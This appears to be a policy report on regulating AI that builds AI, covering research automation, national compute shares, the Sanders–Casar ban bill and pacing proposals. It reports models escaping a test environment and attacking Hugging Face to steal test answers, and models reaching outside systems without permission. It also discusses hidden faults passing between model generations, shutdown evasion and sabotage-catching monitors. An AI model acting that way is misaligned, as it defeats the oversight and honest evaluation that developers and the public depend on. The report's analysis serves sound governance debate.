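# Should states regulate AI that builds AI? The arguments, and what is at stake for countries that make or buy it

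## What it means for AI to build AI, and who makes AI now

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems for much of the work of building the next ones. This is called AI research automation, a term that covers any use of AI to speed up the development of more capable AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. National governments have begun to ask whether the practice needs its own law. The scope of such a law would depend on which parts of the work AI has taken over and where that work happens, which for now is mostly in two countries.

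### The work of making a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts the internal numbers of a very large neural network until the network predicts text well. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which trains the network on scored tasks so that it becomes more likely to use methods that score well. Training and running AI both require compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity.

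Much other work surrounds the training runs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorts AI research and development into six phases and more than sixty tasks, modelled on a US government database of occupations. Staff decide what to work on and how to allocate resources, design experiments, build code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyse the results, and communicate them to colleagues. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, divides the work more roughly into two roles. Research scientists handle tasks such as forming hypotheses, making sense of unexpected results and dividing compute between projects, while research engineers implement experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and generate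 data.

AI has taken over far more of the engineering. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, its developer, according to the company's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. An automated reviewer also checks proposed changes to that code for bugs and security flaws. AI now does more of the data production too. One employee of a frontier developer told the Georgetown workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Developers also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade other models' answers, work that used to require human judgement.

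People still do most of the work of choosing research directions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's six phases. (An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and checking results until it finishes a task.) Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026. Every category had grown by August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

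Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 research papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and pointed out that outsiders can see what frontier laboratories do only through what the laboratories publish, so the most advanced work is also the hardest to observe.

Part of the reason is internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without any public release. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using a new model before the public can. Anthropic's chart of its code output marks Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release. If research speeds up, the gap between the best model inside a company and the best one on sale may grow, and anyone who watches only the products will learn of changes late.

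### Tool, project and closed loop

Public discussion often fails to distinguish three different roles AI can play in building AI. In the most familiar one, AI is a tool. A researcher decides each step, asks a model for code or an explanation, and checks the answer. Toner and colleagues report that some observers consider even heavy use of this kind mundane, like the move from paper to spreadsheets.

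AI can also run a whole project under human direction. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and at a cost of roughly $18,000 in compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. OpenAI says it reached its own goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction,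 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In a closed loop, AI does AI research without any human having to set the goal, approve the steps or judge the result. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from work with a "human on the loop", where an automatic signal such as a test suite scores each change while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In nearly all the research they surveyed, people still audit the outcomes. Anthropic's essay likewise describes "closing the loop" as something in the future and gives no date.

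The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. At an October 2026 event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, members of a working group soon found that they had different processes in mind (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). If people only supply more hardware and approve each proposed step while AI does everything else, they may at some point stop understanding the proposals but keep approving them because the AI argues that they are safe. Conitzer, a computer scientist, compares them to a judge ruling on bail who rarely goes against an opaque system's "high-risk" label for a defendant. Such a process formally includes a human, but that person may have little control over it.

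### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones still. The process that worries or excites frontier developers mostly runs from one model to the next. In automated research, Chen and colleagues write, improvement "compounds across systems, not within one". Model A helps to design, code and test model B, which is more capable and so can do more of the work on model C. Model A need never change, and its developer may go on selling it. Researchers also experiment with something close to what the term suggests, a single program that rewrites its own code. These experiments use agents that edit the instructions, tools and memory around their own model.

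Each round also has to produce something better, which is harder than producing something that works. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so after one short request, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated a series of them. The resulting model was still far weaker than the one that built it. Much of the gap is due to compute, since an ordinary user gets very little and a frontier developer's internal models get a great deal.

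People use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, which causes confusion. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, in a closed loop. But compounding gains and full autonomy can occur separately. Anthropic's essay also describes a future in which gains compound from model to model while people continue to set directions and judge results, and the wider definition already counts this as recursive self-improvement. A closed loop could also stop improving after modest gains. So one person may say that recursive self-improvement has begun and another that it is years away, without disagreeing about any fact.

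### From Good's argument to the debate of 2026

The idea is about as old as AI research. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, set it out in an essay written in 1964 and published the next year. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The argument leaves open how long each round would take, how much hardware and experimentation it would need, and whether the gains would shrink over time.

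For half a century these questions mattered little in practice. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea mathematically as the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself once it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement, but nobody could build a useful one. Conitzer recalls that at a 2017 conference at Asilomar, in California, futurists talked freely about the intelligence explosion while academic researchers avoided the subject, wary because their field had promised too much in earlier periods.

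Frontier developers then made the idea part of their plans. In autumn 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Georgetown workshop had met a few months earlier, partly because the prospect was familiar at such companies but almost unheard of elsewhere. Participants disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, but broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

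The subject reached the general public in 2026. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Anthropic's essay in June argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) noted that the company planned to take the matter to lawmakers. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an overview of the reactions, recorded that Sakana AI, a Japanese research organisation, had opened a laboratory devoted to the subject. In September, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards it.

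Fortune (2026) described the hopes and fears behind these statements. Some researchers expect self-improving AI to find new ways of making AI follow human intentions and values, a problem called alignment. Many safety experts fear that other capabilities would advance faster than alignment. Some people also suspect that companies close to going public have reason to exaggerate. Conitzer thinks some scepticism of this kind is healthy, but doubts that a company would choose to advertise its product by the damage it could do.

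### What a country needs to make AI

A country's capacity to produce AI rests on compute, energy, researchers, data, methods and capital. Compute is the best measured of these. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report from Taipei on the same data, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's chips by number, but it relies more on lower-performance chips, and US export controls limit what it can buy. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, give older figures for data-centre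 capacity, with 75% in the United States and 15% in China.

These figures describe where chips are located, but ownership is distributed differently. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share held by all Chinese companies at that date at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. That omission could be large, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total compute by then, though the range around it is wide. There is less doubt about the American lead in the largest data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026.

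Both countries depend on Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Money follows a similar pattern to compute. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five big US cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for China's main players. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese government funds make that comparison unreliable. China is in a stronger position on energy. American data centres use more energy than those of any other region, but Heffernan lists building power supply for data centres among the areas where China is catching up fastest. The two countries also lead in top AI researchers, according to figures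 from The Economist cited in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

Data and methods are harder to assign to a country because they move between countries. Careful selection of data can make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI reports that an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Methods include compute multipliers, techniques that get the same capability out of less computing. Methods can leak through a model's answers when another developer uses distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that Heffernan cites, estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month lead that American developers would otherwise have from their larger compute.

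Automation changes how these inputs relate. In November, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted a forecast that Claude would eventually discover compute multipliers entirely by itself. If that happened, a country would get from its chips some of what it now gets from its researchers. Anthropic's essay goes further and says that under full recursive self-improvement, compute would determine the pace of progress.

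### Builder and buyer countries

A builder country is one whose companies train frontier models, which today means chiefly the United States and China. A buyer country depends on models, chips or cloud services that others make or control. Most countries are buyers. Song and colleagues count only 32 countries with AI-specific data centres, which leaves about 160 dependent on foreign ones. Having a data centre does not make a country a builder. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has secured access to advanced American compute by accepting US export controls and limits on its work with China. Taiwan manufactures the chips on which both builders rely but still gets its frontier models from abroad. The builders are also buyers, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in the supply of semiconductors. The United States and China differ from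 other countries in that the companies deciding whether to hand AI research over to AI are subject to their laws.

Four positions dominate the debate over what that law should be. Supporters of a ban would forbid companies to develop AI that builds more capable AI, at least beyond some point. Others would allow the work under conditions that a government sets and enforces. A more cautious group of regulators and researchers would first require developers to measure and disclose how far they have automated AI development, then decide on limits once the evidence is better. Opponents of any special rule think the law should deal with what AI systems do, whether people or AI wrote their code.

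## The case for banning AI that builds AI

Supporters of a ban include AI scientists, some employees of frontier developers, campaign groups and a few members of the US Congress. They disagree about how much to forbid. Some would stop only a closed loop, while the main bill in Congress would cover any system that could greatly speed up AI research. Supporters agree that it may be too late to act once a dangerously capable system exists, so they want the law to apply earlier, to the process likely to produce one.

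### Why supporters want to stop the process early

The argument starts from the premise that a company's researchers know less about a system when AI builds it. Researchers who write their own code and run their own experiments learn a lot about the resulting system, including the mistakes they made along the way. When AI does that work, they know mainly what the AI reports and what their own checks find, and those checks cover a smaller share of the work as AI produces more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in September 2026 that companies "can't even align or control their AIs today" and that future systems will be "much smarter and harder to understand", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

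The sponsors of the US bill support the first half of that claim by citing incidents that became public in the summer of 2026, in which models under test reached outside systems without permission. These failures are evidence that developers cannot always contain the models they already have, but not that automating research makes containment harder. To support the second half, supporters rely on reasoning about what happens over several generations of models.

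Suppose model A tends to hide its mistakes from the people who test it. Since models now do much of the grading and code review, A would help decide which behaviour in model B counts as good. B could pick up the same tendency and then help train model C. Developers usually notice an ordinary bug because something stops working. But a fault that makes a model look better in tests gives them no reason to remove it, and choosing the models with the best scores may even strengthen it. If people did the grading and reviewing, someone who did not share the fault would at least have a chance to catch it.

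Faults do not have to accumulate in this way, because developers can correct one generation's faults when they build the next. Automated researchers can also work on safety as well as capability, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models. The outcome depends on whether methods of checking AI systems improve as fast as the systems themselves. Supporters of a ban answer that nobody knows whether they will, and that it is reckless to find out by using frontier models to build their successors.

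A separate worry is that AI progress could outpace society's capacity to prepare and adapt. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which progress accelerates through better network designs, training methods and data alone. Chip factories take years to build, but a developer can use a better training method as soon as it has one. Forethought expects that soon after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether the acceleration would feed on itself is disputed, but even a single large jump would cause problems for a government that needs years to pass a law, hire inspectors and write rules.

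Supporters differ widely on how much time is left. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI researcher, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The AI Futures Project estimates that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially every cognitive task, could arrive within one to ten years. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that if the race is unfettered, the chance of losing control within "the next few decades" is "way above 50%". These are personal judgements, and only the shortest would leave too little time to pass a law at the usual pace.

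Finally, supporters argue that a government that delays may lose the ability to respond. Governments can recall a drug or ground an aircraft once they see the harm, but supporters doubt that they could do the same with an AI system capable of evading shutdown. Kokotajlo adds a political reason, which applies even if the technical problem of control is solved. Kokotajlo argues that the companies would then have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", with superintelligent systems obeying a tiny handful of people. A legislature that had waited until then might have little power over those people.

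Much of the case therefore rests on the argument that an unnecessary ban would delay the benefits of advanced AI, while failing to impose a necessary one may leave the world no second chance. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the US bill, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on which, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%.

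The asymmetry would hold even if the true figure were much lower than Hubinger's. But it depends on a ban reducing the danger, which is doubtful if the work moves to another country. Delay would also harm people if advanced AI would have produced the medical breakthroughs that even the bill's sponsors hope for.

### Red lines and calls for limits

Researchers from China and Western countries made an early attempt to turn this reasoning into a rule in March 2024, when they met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks from AI. Their joint statement listed several red lines, one of which ruled out AI that copies or improves itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covered creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer the methods behind today's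 AI, signed the statement.

This wording would allow most of what frontier developers do now. A company would comply if its staff chose the projects, took part in the work and approved the resulting model, however much of the code AI wrote. A closed loop would not comply. The word "approval" is the weak point because, as Conitzer warned, people may approve proposals they no longer understand. The scientists also required human "assistance", so a signature alone would not qualify, but they did not say how much assistance is enough.

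By September 2026 the calls concerned work already under way. On 14 September Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, published a statement on AI governance. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) summarises one of its demands, that countries press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until the research to make it safe has been done. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, adopted the demand on the institute's behalf. The institute is a think tank that also runs a petition to halt the development of superintelligence.

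Brakel was responding to a joint statement in which heads of state called for control of frontier AI. He welcomed it but wanted more, including binding oversight by bodies independent of the companies. He also asked governments to invest in hardware verification, technology for checking how others use their chips, so that a future agreement could include both China and the United States. He warned governments not to give the companies a "liability shield", meaning legal protection from claims for harm their systems cause.

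Türk and Brakel ask for a limit that lasts until a condition is met, which is a weaker demand than a permanent ban. It would still reverse the burden of proof, because a government that wants to stop a line of AI research must now show that it is dangerous, whereas under this proposal developers would have to wait for evidence that it is safe. Much would depend on who judges that evidence, since a company under commercial pressure might accept it too early and a regulator blamed only for disasters might never accept it.

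### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and temporarily pause advanced AI.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first definition is much looser in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill. It covers a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone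 could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor relying only on the summary could argue that superintelligence already exists.

The bill deals with AI research in its ban on precursor traits. According to Del Schlangen, who quotes the text in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026), a trait counts as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill names six. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, and the ban on deployment covers internal use. The list also includes the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's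 own functions.

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). But the bill uses the term only once, without defining it, and its first precursor trait is much broader. That trait can apply even if gains do not compound from one model to the next and people are still involved in the process. A developer could comply with the Beijing red line by keeping people involved and denying its models the access they would need to act alone, but human supervision is no defence under the bill if a model has the capacity the trait describes.

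The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. According to Stan, it would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Outside experts on an advisory board would give scientific advice. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

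For systems without a precursor trait, then, the bill would begin with a pause and move to licensing. An administration could prolong the pause by being slow to staff the department or write the rules, as easily out of hostility to the new department as out of caution about AI.

Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill's summary calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a trade news site, describes this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The state could also seize intellectual property and other assets linked to a violation.

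Schlangen's second objection is that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. This matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A company that trains a larger model while suspecting that it will be good at AI research might be reckless even if that was not its aim. Supporters of a ban could reasonably reply that they want companies to stop when they are unsure what a model will be able to do.

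The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites Meta's statement in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the announcement, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up its commitment. Casar told Roll Call that leaving safety to voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". The argument has some force because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would stop all American developers together.

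The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to restrain foreign developers, but it would not delay the domestic pause until these measures were in place. Some people in the technology industry object to pausing first. China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington in the week the bill was introduced. During the visit, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, Roll Call reported.

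The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and the Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Some groups that share the sponsors' fears are less supportive. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but favoured "a more measured approach". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) observed that even if the bill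 fails, it shows that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

### Would the bill outlaw AI already in use?

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would criminalize today's AI because of what later AI might do. As evidence, he cites the press release that accompanied the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, in which the sponsors wrote that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, current models have the first precursor trait, and the bill would ban anyone from developing or possessing them.

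The objection depends partly on what it means to "automate" the process of AI research. If a system must be able to carry out the whole process, no current model is known to qualify, because people still choose most research directions and decide which results to pursue. An ordinary coding assistant would qualify if automating any part of the process were enough. The press release supports this broader reading, but a court would look first at the bill, which lists "greatly accelerate" as an alternative to "automate". This suggests that automating means more than helping researchers work faster.

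The narrower reading does not exempt the strongest models, because they may still "greatly accelerate" research. Schlangen cites an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in research and development. He allows that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly", though in ordinary English it seems to. A prosecutor would still have to connect the acceleration to a particular model, since METR's estimate concerns the whole company. But the bill refers to a model's capacity, so it would not matter that most customers use the model to write letters or check accounts. On the bill's text, the objection succeeds for the best models at frontier developers but is much less certain for weaker ones.

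Casar partly answered this objection at the bill's launch, where he said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about what the technology could do for medicine. Tom's Guide also concluded that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. This answers the objection to the pause, because most AI systems fall below its compute threshold, but not the objection to the ban on precursor traits, which applies to any system with any of the six traits.

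Casar's statement in the press release contains a better answer. He said that the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The words "instead of humans" would exempt tools that assist researchers but cover systems that replace them, which is close to banning a closed loop. The definition of the trait that Schlangen quotes contains no such words. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model by removing the capability that made it illegal. Removal is easier to imagine for knowledge of biological weapons than for AI research, where the useful skills are largely ones customers pay for, such as writing and testing software.

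A supporter could also accept the objection and defend the result. If current models already speed up the development of more dangerous ones, a law that exempted them would fail to achieve its purpose, and Casar did speak of an immediate halt. This position is coherent, but it makes the bill far more drastic than a ban on a future technology. It also leaves the problem of fair warning, because people who face 20 years in prison should be able to tell beforehand whether the model on their computer is legal.

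Casar has since proposed a narrower measure. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, and he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress and might even attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If the skinny bill uses that Act's first precursor trait, it will cover the same models. To exclude them, its drafters would need to include the human role in the definition, as the Beijing scientists did, and decide how much of the work people must still do.

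## The case for allowing it under government conditions

Some supporters of regulation would let companies keep using AI to build AI, but only while they meet certain conditions. A developer might have to show that its safety measures match its model's abilities, or that someone on its staff can explain what its agents did. If it fails a condition, it must stop the work that condition covers until it fixes the problem. This position appeals to people who share the fears behind the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act but do not want to give up the technology's benefits. Leaders of some of the companies that the conditions would bind also support it, which has helped it politically and made its critics suspicious.

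### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a short statement asking the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast AI development proceeds, without necessarily stopping it. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow them all down.

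*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces a count from the evening of publication, with 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These were about 10%, 3% and 2% of employees, based on staff numbers on LinkedIn. The statement therefore had strong support among senior researchers, but only a small minority of staff signed it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's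 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By 4 August the statement had more than 1,300 signatories, and *STATEMENT* (2026), from the office of New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer, announced his support.

The statement drew so many signatories partly because it leaves open when to slow down, by how much and who would decide. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to be fatal, thought the wording far too soft. He doubted that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the signatories wanted time for, would help once self-improvement was seriously under way.

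Some politicians did not want to wait for Washington. In a letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on frontier developers to immediately negotiate among themselves a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They said this would supplement government action, which they expected to move more slowly than the technology.

### Checkpoints and outside inspectors

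Most proposals for conditional permission have the same form, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) set out before the current debate. If a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until it is. People can agree to such a rule without agreeing on how soon the capability will arrive. By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published such policies. But each company wrote its own policy and could change it, so the commitments depended on the company's willingness to keep them.

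During 2026 Amodei proposed handing more and more of this to outsiders. In June he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails mandatory safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). But a rule about releases would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

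Amodei's September essay dealt with work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that in July OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that disregarded its instructions just as much could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he argued that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce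 the danger.

The first step in the Anthropic co-founder's plan was to place outside evaluators in every frontier developer, with ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily. Their job is to check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts". Because the evaluators only verify and report, someone else must have the power to stop work.

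Checkpoints are meant to supply that power. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists Amodei's "capability checkpoints" among recent ideas for pacing. In November, Amodei proposed a law to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The developer would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. A government agency or a government-licensed organisation would then test the model. If the model had reached a threshold and the protections fell short, the developer could not go on to the next stage.

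For example, the threshold might be the ability to run a month-long research project without help, and the matching protection might be a monitoring system that catches most acts of sabotage when testers deliberately plant them. A company whose model could do the project but whose monitors missed the sabotage would have to wait. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how good the monitoring must be for a given level of ability.

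An order to stop also works only if the company can obey it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, welcomed the evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn off its models and agents "now and in the future", as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported.

### A compulsory delay and a cap on compute

A checkpoint works only if the tests reveal what a model can do, but a compulsory delay applies whatever the tests show, so it protects against abilities that the testers missed. In August 2026 Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *How to Pace the US Frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American law. According to a summary by Bodkin and colleagues, the proposals include a compulsory delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research, and caps on compute for capabilities research.

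In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. He proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, so that people could study the model and test its safety. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the proposal to a "control rod", which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the period, and that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work.

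The delay would limit how often gains can compound. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four models a year to each help build the next, and a 60-day wait about six. But the delay would not limit how much each model improves on the last. A developer could also keep running its older models during the wait, on as many chips as it could afford.

A cap on research compute would directly restrict automated AI research, because however many ideas automated researchers have, they need chips to test them. Anthropic expects compute to determine how fast AI progresses under full recursive self-improvement. If it does, a cap would become more effective as people did less of the research. To enforce the cap, a government would need records of how each developer divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Inspectors could compare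 these records with what the chips had run, and a developer that reached its limit would have to postpone further experiments.

Both rules would encourage companies to label their research in whatever way suits them. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model a better product and a more useful research assistant. If safety work is exempt, a company has a reason to describe as much of its research as possible as safety work, and an inspector would often struggle to prove it wrong.

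### Two thresholds and four safeguards

An earlier proposal, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. The writing team included researchers at Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China and at Western safety organisations. The paper starts from the Beijing red line and observes that nobody had settled what would count as meaningful human approval. It then names two points in the automation of AI research and the protections that developers should have ready by each.

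Developers reach Threshold One when AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. A company has reached this threshold if giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would.

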